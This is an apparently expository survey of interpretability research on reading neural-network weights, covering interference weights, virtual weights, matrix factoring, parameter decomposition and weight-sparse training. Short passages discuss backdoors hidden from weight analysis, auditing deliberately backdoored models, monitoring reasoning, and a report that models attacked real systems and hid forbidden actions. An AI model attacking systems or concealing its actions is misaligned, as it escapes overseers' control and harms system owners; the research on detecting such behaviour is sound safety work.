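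| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights instead did far worse. Even the most heavily pruned model in the table still has 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Removing 99% of the weights left about as many as the original model has parameters, but performance suffered badly.

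A better score probably wouldn't solve the problem. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. When the researchers counted only the weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, tens of percent were still helpful. For a single-layer model, that means tens of millions of weights to interpret.

Many of these weights help very little, so a reader could study fewer of them and still account for most of the total helpfulness. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. In the whole model, that would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. But these figures come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

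Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units. The same computation can take many weights to describe with one set of units and few with another. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word, and each raises the scores of 1,000 tokens that can begin the next one. Describing this as connections between tokens takes a million weights. Describing it with one unit for "a word has ended" and another for "begin a new word" takes 2,001. Removing useless weights can't produce this shorter description, because all of the million weights are helpful.

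Some of the transcoder's features also have several meanings, and the attention heads probably have several functions each. Better units might therefore help in more than one part of the model, although nobody has yet found a set that makes the model sparse. The model is very small, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so these percentages may not apply to larger or more fully trained models.

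### Cheaper scores from co-activation

It would be far too expensive to measure helpfulness for every connection in a large model. Two cheaper scores use how often features are active together. If $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations, the expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

$$\text{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\big[a_s\,[a_t>0]\big]\,V_{st},$$

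where the inner bracket is 1 when $t$ is active and 0 otherwise. It measures how much $s$ contributes to $t$ on average, counting only the tokens where $t$ is active. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more importance to strong activations of $t$:

$$\text{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

If two features are never active together, both scores are zero, however large the virtual weight is. This removes many interference weights, but it also removes successful inhibition. If $s$ switches $t$ off every time $s$ fires, $a_s a_t$ is always zero, and the connection looks the same as one between two unrelated features. If $s$ only weakened $t$, the connection would get a negative score. The scores could therefore miss how Claude's features for familiar people suppress its "can't answer" features.

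Detecting such a connection requires calculating what $t$ would have done without it. Turner and colleagues do this for weights that go to features, so their effectiveness score can count the effect of a weight that keeps a feature off.

The co-activation scores also depend on the text used to compute them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that TWERA can differ greatly from the virtual weights themselves, which limits its use as a weight-based method. For example, a virtual weight of 0.01 between two features that are often strongly active together can rank above a weight of 1 between features that are rarely active together.

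Olah and colleagues compared the scores that take little compute on their 128-feature model. They argue that a score doesn't need to find every real weight, since some matter much more than others. When they judged each score by the total effect on the loss of the weights it found, the results were much more promising.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this toy model in *Matryoshka Attribution*. To reproduce its behaviour reliably, they had to keep the projection into 16 dimensions fixed during training. They then tested two other ways to score the weights. One was a standard gradient-based score. The other learns a ranking of the weights by keeping a different number of top weights at each step and adjusting the ranking to lower the loss. Both were much better than ERA, TWERA and co-activation frequency at finding the real weights.

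Arora and colleagues also object to testing weights one at a time, because several weights may interact when removed together. When they used their learned ranking to remove a group of interference weights, the loss fell below that of the intact model. This supports the idea that some interference weights make the network perform worse, at least in a toy model whose true connections are known.

### Can interference weights be ignored?

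Interference weights help determine the model's output, even if they exist only because of limited space. A researcher may be able to leave them out when studying what a model has learned, but they could matter when predicting what it will do on every input.

Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. The five vectors from the start of this section show how this could work. Suppose they now represent five classes. An input contains evidence of 1 for class 1 and none for the others, so the network gives class 1 a score of 1 and class 2 a score of 0.31. An attacker then adds evidence of 0.65 for class 3. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the interference weights change the scores:

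$$\text{class 1: } 1 - 0.81\times0.65 = 0.47, \qquad \text{class 2: } 0.31 + 0.31\times0.65 = 0.51.$$

The network now chooses class 2, for which there is no evidence at all.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks on a similar task and used an automatic search to find attacks. The attacks closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between class vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, the vectors no longer had to overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

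The link was weaker in more realistic networks. In image classifiers with ten classes, the overlaps predicted how attacks would affect the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the final representation had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause. They mainly studied output-class vectors, so the role of interference between hidden features is less certain.

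The definitions can also fail on unusual inputs, because effectiveness, helpfulness and the co-activation scores all measure what a weight does on a particular collection of text. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in that text, the weights that implement the backdoor may look useless, and a researcher who removed all apparent interference would also remove the evidence of the backdoor.

Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less than real ones for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They suggest that our ability to understand a whole model from its weights may depend on whether it is true.

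## How many weights there are, and how to choose among them

Even if researchers could discard every interference weight, they would have too many weights left to read. This barrier of dimensionality and scale has three parts. A single tensor can be too large to display. A network has many more pairs of units than stored weights. And a person can think about only a few connections at once, however good the display is.

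### Counting weights and pairs

In a transformer with a 768-dimensional residual stream and four MLP blocks of 3,072 neurons each, every block has 768 × 3,072 weights leading into its neurons and the same number leading out. The four blocks therefore have about 18.9 million weights. These dimensions are plausible for a small language model, such as the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits into simpler parts.

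Each neuron also has a direct virtual weight to every neuron in a later block. Four blocks form six pairs, and each pair of blocks has 3,072² virtual weights, which makes about 56.6 million. With $L$ blocks of $n$ neurons and a stream of $d$ dimensions, the ratio of virtual weights to stored MLP weights is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 L(L-1)\,n^2}{2Lnd} = \frac{(L-1)\,n}{4d}.$$

The blocks here are four times as wide as the stream, so the ratio is $L-1$. A model with 50 such blocks would have 49 times as many virtual weights as stored ones, not counting paths through attention heads.

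A single neuron also has many weights. A neuron in the last of the four blocks has 768 stored incoming weights, each from an unlabelled coordinate of the stream. If we replace these with connections from earlier neurons, which we can label, we get 9,216 connections.

Learned features raise the count much further. Ameisen and colleagues trained 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these are spread evenly over the layers, they form between 225 trillion and 450 trillion pairs in different layers, depending on the number of layers.

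The companies with the strongest models generally don't publish parameter counts, but Braun and colleagues give the range for neural networks as "millions to trillions", and Cammarata writes about studying neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Someone who spent one second on each weight and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about eight years to get through the small model's 56.6 million virtual weights. A trillion weights would take about 139,000 years, and 225 trillion would take about 31 million years.

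### What fits in one person's head

Computers can store and sort these numbers, but that doesn't solve the problem of understanding them. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues cover only one prompt, and even after pruning they often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the researchers consider too much to interpret at once. For a prompt about an acronym, they pruned the same graph to four sizes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features account for:

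| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes fits comfortably on a page, but it leaves out a large part of the explanation.

The researchers make the graphs smaller by merging similar features by hand. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three excite the same later features, so a single box can represent them. On another prompt, their differences might matter. The researchers tried to automate the merging by clustering the features' vectors or their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

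### Starting with the largest weights

*Visualizing Weights* sets aside the question of which neurons to study and covers only which of their connections to examine, usually the largest. Each neuron also has a long tail of small weights. According to the article, these probably matter, because a polysemantic neuron could have an important but subtle function that depends on them.

A neuron's small weights can matter even when a few large ones account for most of the sum of squared weights. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 incoming weights, ten of size 1 and 990 of size 0.05. The ten large weights make up 80% of the sum of squares. If every sending neuron has an activation of 1 and all the weights are positive, the large weights contribute 10 to the neuron's input and the small ones 49.5. If the signs of the small weights are random, they mostly cancel and typically contribute only about 1.6 in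 either direction. To tell whether the small weights matter, we therefore need to know their signs and which sending neurons are active together, as well as the sizes of the weights. When 60 of the weakly connected neurons are active and none of the ten strongly connected ones are, the small weights could supply an input of 3 and make the neuron fire, and a list of its largest weights would not show why.

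Ranking weights by size also ignores differences in the scale of the sending neurons' activations. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, as described earlier, can change its rank among the inputs to every neuron it feeds without changing the network's function. Multiplying each weight by the sending neuron's typical activation corrects for this. A weight of 0.2 from a neuron with an activation of 30 contributes 6, whereas a weight of 2 from a neuron with an activation of 1 contributes 2. But the corrected ranking depends on the inputs used to measure the activations.

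Size is an even less reliable guide for virtual weights between learned features. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many went to features with no clear relation to games. When they sorted the list by TWERA, the co-activation score described in the previous section, many of the unrelated features disappeared, while another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed. Some connections with high TWERA values had extremely small virtual weights, so ranking by size would have missed them, though co-activation alone may explain their high scores.

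### What magnitude pruning shows about the tail

Magnitude pruning sets every weight whose absolute value is below a chosen threshold to zero. Many networks can lose a large share of their weights this way and still perform well, especially if training continues afterwards. This doesn't prove that the small weights had no effect.

The result shows only that some network without those weights can perform about as well on average. Further training changes the remaining weights, which may take over what the removed ones did. Even without further training, damage to a rare behaviour may barely change the average loss. If the removed weights matter on one token in 100,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.00005 nats.

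Pruning by size can also remove the wrong weights. In the one-layer transformer from the previous section, it did far more damage than pruning by effectiveness. A network that still works after losing 80% of its weights can have billions left, so pruning may not make it small enough to read. *Visualizing Weights* expresses the hope that sparse networks would have less of a tail, but calls it speculative to draw conclusions from them about ordinary networks.

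### Factoring the weights into three colours

A researcher can summarise all the weights instead of choosing a few. A hidden layer of an image network has too many input channels for each to have its own colour, but the researcher can combine them into three mixtures and give each mixture a colour.

Take a neuron with a 5 by 5 window and 256 input channels. Its 6,400 weights form a matrix $W$ with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Factoring approximates this matrix as a product,

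$$W \approx SH,$$

where $S$ has 25 rows and three columns, and $H$ has three rows and 256 columns. Each row of $H$ is a factor, or a fixed mixture of input channels. Each row of $S$ gives the amounts of the three factors at one position.

Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, requires every entry of $S$ and $H$ to be zero or positive. Weights can be negative, so *Visualizing Weights* uses a one-sided version, in which only one of the two matrices has this restriction. One way to compute it is as follows:

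1. Write $W$ as a positive part minus a negative part, and stack the two parts on top of each other. The stacked matrix has no negative entries.
2. Fill $S$ and $H$ with random positive numbers.
3. Adjust $S$ to reduce the squared error while holding $H$ fixed, then adjust $H$ while holding $S$ fixed. Repeat until the error stops falling.
4. Subtract the lower half of $S$ from the upper half, so that the amounts can have either sign.
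5. At each position, use the three amounts to set the levels of red, green and blue.

A smaller example shows what this finds. Suppose a car neuron has only two positions, top and bottom, and four input channels, of which two detect windows and two detect wheels. Two factors describe it exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4&-0.6&-0.3\\-0.4&-0.2&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\-0.4&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0\\0&0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

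One factor mixes the window channels and the other mixes the wheel channels. The amounts show that windows excite the neuron at the top and inhibit it at the bottom, and that wheels do the reverse. Without the restriction on signs, a factor such as "windows minus wheels" would fit the weights equally well but be harder to interpret.

*Visualizing Weights* recommends these pictures as a simple way to look at many neurons at once. They show whether the weights have an orderly spatial structure, a quick check that a neuron has learned something. But they don't show what the structure is for, because red stands for a mixture of channels that nobody has labelled yet.

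Even without labels, the pictures revealed weight banding. In the last few layers of some networks, including the layer mixed5b of InceptionV1, the weights of every neuron form horizontal stripes. This happens in networks that end their convolutional layers with global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over the whole image. The stripes may be a way to record vertical position before pooling discards it. A researcher can investigate this by training a network without pooling and looking at the same kind of picture, which takes much less time than studying its neurons one by one.

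### Two factors behind six detectors

Factoring is most useful when several neurons share the same factors. *Visualizing Weights* factored the weights from the layer conv2d2 to six of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. Much of the structure was explained by two factors, one a mixture of neurons that respond to high frequencies and the other of neurons that respond to low frequencies. The six detectors combine the two factors in different spatial patterns. For example, a detector for texture on the left has positive amounts of the high-frequency factor on the left and of the low-frequency factor on the right.

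Six neurons with a 3 by 3 window and 192 input channels have 10,368 weights. With two shared factors, these can be approximated using 492 numbers, of which 108 are amounts and 384 are channel weights.

To label the factors, the researchers applied feature visualisation to each one and then listed the neurons that contribute most:

| Factor | Weights of the five neurons shown |
|---|---|
| High frequency | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
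| Low frequency | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |

The larger numbers in the first row don't make the high-frequency factor more important, since we can double a factor and halve its amounts without changing the product. We can still compare numbers within a row by their ratios. The fifth low-frequency neuron contributes 77% as much as the first, so the list has no natural place to stop. Factoring has reduced the long-tail problem, but we still have to decide how many neurons to inspect.

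### What factoring costs

A factor can be polysemantic even when the neurons in it are not. The boundary detector described earlier receives input from high-low frequency detectors of both orientations, and *Visualizing Weights* reports that basic factoring puts both into one component. This is expected because factoring groups channels by the pattern of their weights, regardless of what the channels represent. If two channels have exactly proportional weights at every position, the matrix contains no information that could separate them.

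Activation functions also apply to individual neurons rather than to factors. Suppose a factor contains equal parts of two ReLU neurons. If their inputs before the ReLU are 2 and −2, their outputs are 2 and 0, and the factor's total is 2. If both inputs are 0, the total is 0. The inputs add up to 0 in both cases, so we can't calculate the factor's total by adding up the inputs and applying a single ReLU. To explain why the factor is active, we have to look at each neuron separately.

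Finally, factoring each neuron separately gives each one its own basis, so red in one neuron's picture doesn't represent the same factor as red in another's. With three factors each, 256 neurons would have 768 factors, three times as many as the 256 input channels that the factors were supposed to simplify. To follow a computation through several layers, a researcher has to convert the factors back into neurons.

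The method minimises squared error, so it has the same weakness as ranking weights by size. A few components often explain most of the variance of the weights, but the large weights also explained most of it in the example of the neuron with 1,000 inputs.

### Restricting the question to addition

Another way to reduce the number of weights is to study one task, as Ameisen and colleagues did in the addition study mentioned earlier. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller 18-layer model all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=" with numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only the features active on at least ten prompts, which left 2,931 in the smaller model.

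The researchers could describe each feature completely on such a small set of inputs. They drew a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and coloured each square by the feature's activation at the equals sign. A feature that responds to one number appears as a straight line, one that responds to a particular sum as a diagonal, and one that responds to final digits as a regular pattern of dots.

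The features fall into three main types. "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers being added, such as when it ends in 9. "Lookup-table" features respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. "Sum" features respond to a property of the answer, such as ending in 5. The virtual weights mostly connect these types sensibly, so that add features excite the matching lookup-table features, which excite the matching sum features. For 36 + 59, one path calculates the final digit while others estimate the size of the answer, and together they give 95.

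The intermediate step is necessary for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, the input to a feature that depends directly on the two numbers is a sum of separate contributions,

$$f(x,y) = p(x) + q(y) + c,$$

and it follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

Suppose the feature fires when $f$ is positive, and that it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature therefore also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. So no choice of weights lets a feature detect a sum of exactly 5 in one step.

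The researchers tested the paths by reversing the activations of some features. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed correct, and 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

This is the clearest case of readable virtual weights in a large language model, but it depends on an unusually convenient task, with a complete list of 10,000 inputs that most tasks don't have. Choosing features by how often they are active can also remove relevant ones. Only six of the prompts have a sum of exactly 5, so a feature active only on those would fall below the cut-off of ten. The 2,931 features still form about 4.3 million pairs, which the researchers built an interactive display to explore a few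 at a time. Their finding that most connections were interpretable is a judgement, not a measured percentage.

### What automated agents take over

Since 2025, AI agents have taken over part of this work. Cammarata argues for studying a network's own neurons with experiments "at agentic scale", and Tigges and colleagues had agents run such experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. A language model given only these descriptions could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

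This mainly helps with labelling the ends of weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so describing each one is a large but manageable job for agents. The model has about 222,000 times as many pairs of neurons in different layers. An agent still needs a way to choose among these pairs, and there is not yet good evidence that language models interpret connections well. In the test with groups of similar features, Claude Opus 4.7 did only somewhat better than chance, even when it could see which later features each feature connected to.

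One promising way to choose among the weights is to look for what changed during fine-tuning, the additional training a model is given for some purpose. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and used the comparison to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. Like the weight-based measure for bilinear networks, the comparison requires an earlier version of the model but not the trigger. It can't reveal anything that was in the model before fine-tuning.

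Other tools don't examine the weights. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. When agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those using the comparison methods, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. The descriptions can help an investigator find out what a model represents while it processes a particular input, but not which weights produced that representation.

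### The move away from complete explanation

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had produced much of the work on virtual weights, announced a change of direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Over the preceding year the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

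Much of the explanation lies in what safety work now needs. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which becomes less informative as models do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. Reading internal activations can help with both problems. Researchers have struggled to explain the weights completely, but have had more success translating activations into text.

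Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith, Nanda and six others, describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment.

These decisions are evidence about which research will produce useful results soonest, but they don't show that the weights are unreadable. Cammarata, looking at the same field, is more hopeful about reverse engineering than before. But investigating a single incident is a much smaller task than explaining a whole model, because investigators can start from the activations on one transcript and ignore every weight that had no effect there, including weights that would matter only on some future input.

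## Splitting trained weights into parts, and training networks with few weights

The methods described so far study a network's trained weights unchanged, or products of those weights. A newer strategy, parameter decomposition, splits each trained matrix into simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. Another, weight-sparse training, produces a new network in which nearly all the weights are zero.

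### Rank-one parts

The simplest part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, $uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ are two vectors. If we write the input as a column, this part takes the dot product of the input with $v$ and adds that multiple of $u$ to the output. It works like a neuron without the non-linear function: $v$ determines what it responds to and $u$ determines what it adds. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

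On the input (4, 0), the second part contributes nothing, and we could delete it without changing the output.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. The standard one, singular value decomposition, uses vectors at right angles and never produces more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Braun and colleagues allow more parts than that, because a network with features in superposition may use one matrix for more operations than the matrix has dimensions. They also choose parts by their effect on the network's final output, whereas singular value decomposition, like the factoring described in the previous section, depends only on the numbers in the matrix.

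### What counts as a good split

Braun and colleagues set four requirements. The parts must be parameter-faithful, which means that they add up to the original weights. In practice the rank-one parts, called subcomponents, leave a small remainder $\Delta$:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta.$$

Training keeps $\Delta$ small, and including it makes the sum exact.

The split must also be minimal, so that the network needs as few subcomponents as possible on any one input. A second network, the causal-importance function, uses the model's activations to estimate which ones are needed, giving each subcomponent a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. Training pushes these values down. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there, partly or wholly, would not affect the output, while 1 means that removing it would.

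The third requirement, mechanistic faithfulness, prevents the causal-importance function from simply calling everything unimportant. The training procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and runs the model with the altered matrix

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

The predictions should stay almost the same for every permitted choice of the $m_c$. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.

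Finally, each part should be simple. Limiting it to rank one helps but isn't enough. Suppose that two unrelated subcomponents add the same vector $u$ in different contexts, much as the "John" neuron does for the password cracker and the evangelist. Then

$$uv_1^{\top}+uv_2^{\top}=u(v_1+v_2)^{\top},$$

so a single rank-one matrix could contain both. To discourage this, training adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency with which a subcomponent is important. One subcomponent that matters on 2% of tokens then costs more than two that matter on 1% each.

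### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once and checking the output would be much easier, but that test can miss subcomponents whose effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the easier test would label both as unimportant. But both take part in the computation, and removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so the stricter test counts both as important.

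The easier test would also accept a decomposition that explains nothing. For example, a decomposition could have a separate set of weights for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is "important" only there. These parts would amount to a lookup table, but they would pass the easier test because each one matches the model's output perfectly when the others are removed. They would fail the stricter test because the parts for other texts may be switched on at the same time, which would change the output.

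If one set of subcomponents explains the network's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Researchers trying to understand a whole network could then combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of broader behaviour, which they can't do with the attribution graphs described in earlier sections.

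### From toy models to a language model

Some of the same researchers introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. Its parts were whole parameter vectors, each as large as the network, so storing a hundred of them took a hundred times the memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition followed in June 2025. It used the rank-one subcomponents, which take less memory, trained a causal-importance function, and drew the strengths $m_c$ at random. The experiments in both papers mainly used toy models whose mechanisms researchers already knew, so they could check that the method found them. Later work applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 Small.

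Random choices rarely include the worst case. If the output breaks only when 20 particular subcomponents are off, and each is on or off with equal probability, about one random draw in a million has that combination. The version of May 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for harmful combinations by repeatedly adjusting the strengths of the unimportant subcomponents in whichever direction damages the predictions most. It then trains the decomposition to withstand these changes. The other main addition was the penalty on frequency.

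Braun and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were used, and on average 205 were important at a given token position.

The original model's loss is 2.71. The loss of the decomposed model depends on which subcomponents stay on, and the researchers compared each value with the original model's loss during training:

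| Subcomponents used, without the remainder | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise from 2.71 to 3.02 leaves the last row no better than the original model was after 8% of its training. Much of what the model learned later must therefore depend on subcomponents that the causal-importance function rates as unimportant.

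A larger problem is that the adversarial search found combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents whose removal ruins the model. The change in predictions, measured by KL divergence (zero when the predictions stay the same), was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160 steps. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

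Some fragility may be unavoidable, because an adversary with enough freedom can add up the accidental interference from many unused parts until it breaks even a correct decomposition. Braun and colleagues don't know how much robustness a faithful decomposition should have, though they think theirs could have substantially more.

They also compared subcomponents with transcoder features. With each method's standard training, the decomposition lost less performance for a given number of active units. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective, but the decomposition's performance fell less when the test differed from the training. When a language model had to pick out the text that didn't belong in a group, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

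Transcoders tend to split a broad feature into many narrow ones when researchers allow them more features. In the decomposition, by contrast, the number of subcomponents in use stayed almost the same when researchers allowed anywhere from half to four times as many. This is encouraging because it suggests that the number reflects something about the model and not just the researchers' settings.

### Attention computations spread over several heads

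The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices. A subcomponent of either matrix can therefore belong to several heads. As with learned features, the attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. The model's second attention layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

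One of these pairs makes the model attend to recent tokens. Both of its subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens, and the pair is active in most of the layer's six heads. When the researchers subtracted its contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended to them a fair amount. Someone who studied the heads one by one would have called one of them the "previous-token head" and missed the other heads' contribution.

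A more specialised pair connects forms of "to be" and similar verbs with an earlier "it", as in "it is" or "it seems". The pair works mostly in one head and a little in a second. It sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. The query subcomponent also responds to the verb in "she is", but it is usually unimportant there because no matching key is present. Its causal importance therefore depends on the rest of the text as well as on what it responds to.

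### Six subcomponents or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible in two ways. In the first, they removed as many subcomponents as they could while keeping the right prediction, which left six. Four of these carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

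With only these six subcomponents active, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when an adversary could switch removed subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can promote "her" but can't suppress the rest of the network, much of which promotes other words.

The second way required the explanation to withstand such an adversary, and it kept 150 subcomponents. The two paths were still the most prominent. Removing the last subcomponent of the "female" path from the full model changed the top prediction to "his", so the model does use that path. The set of 150 was still incomplete, because the adversary could lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

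The difference between six and 150 is discouraging for someone who hopes to read weights. A four-layer model needs well over a hundred parts to choose one pronoun, and the researchers did not try to understand all of them.

### Rewriting one part by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, editing it should change only one behaviour. Braun and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They replaced the vector it adds with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

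They compared this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text near the emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The edit is a useful check on the description of this subcomponent, but the researchers chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, and most behaviours will be harder to isolate.

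### How far decomposition lowers the barriers

Parameter decomposition describes the original network more directly than a transcoder does. Every combination of subcomponents is a set of weights that the original architecture could have, and all the subcomponents plus the remainder add up to the actual weights. Even if a backdoor's trigger never occurs in the text used for the decomposition, that sum includes the weights behind the backdoor. But those weights may be in the remainder or in subcomponents that never seem important, so a researcher who examines only the subcomponents that seem important would miss them.

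Researchers still have to look at the texts on which a subcomponent matters in order to label it, and some subcomponents have several meanings. For instance, one on the "female" path also matters in scientific writing.

The problem of indirect interactions is only partly solved. Query and key subcomponents interact through a product of weights, which can be computed without running the model. But interactions between MLP blocks still pass through non-linear functions. Braun and colleagues traced these connections with gradients on individual prompts, so their graphs have the same limits as other attribution graphs. Preliminary tests suggest that the subcomponents interact more simply than they might have, but the method doesn't require them to.

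Splitting the weights into subcomponents leaves far fewer connections to study for a single input, but only slightly fewer for the whole model. The roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use form about 50 million pairs, nearly as many as the 56.6 million virtual weights between the model's neurons, while the 205 that matter at one position form only about 21,000. This model is also very small, and nobody has yet reported a decomposition of one close to the size of the models people use.

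### Training with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of non-zero weights, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could become non-zero again if later training made it large enough.

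In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. A neuron that could take input from 4,000 coordinates of the residual stream would use about four of them. This sparsity favors keeping each concept in one coordinate, because spreading it over many would require many weights. It also prevents the stream from being rotated freely, since a rotation would make most of the zero weights non-zero. We can therefore try to label individual coordinates, which have no special meaning in the design of an ordinary transformer.

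Zero weights alone don't make a network easier to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested pruning an image model after training, which sets some of its weights to zero. Pruning made the weights more modular, with strong connections inside groups of neurons and weak ones between groups. But the sets of units that the model needed to recognise each class became no smaller, and the classes shared as many of them as before. The benefit in OpenAI's models probably comes from training the network with few nonzero weights.

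### Nine connections that close a string

To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every unit outside it fixed at its average activation. The units were neurons, attention channels, and points where a block reads from or writes to a coordinate of the residual stream. At equal overall loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

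One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP block computes two values. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark, and copies the second value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

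The two neurons and two attention channels in the middle of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit from the weights without choosing the task first, but they don't expect this for their other examples. In a circuit that counts brackets, for example, the main units have 283 connections, and less central units that the researchers left out have another 1,217.

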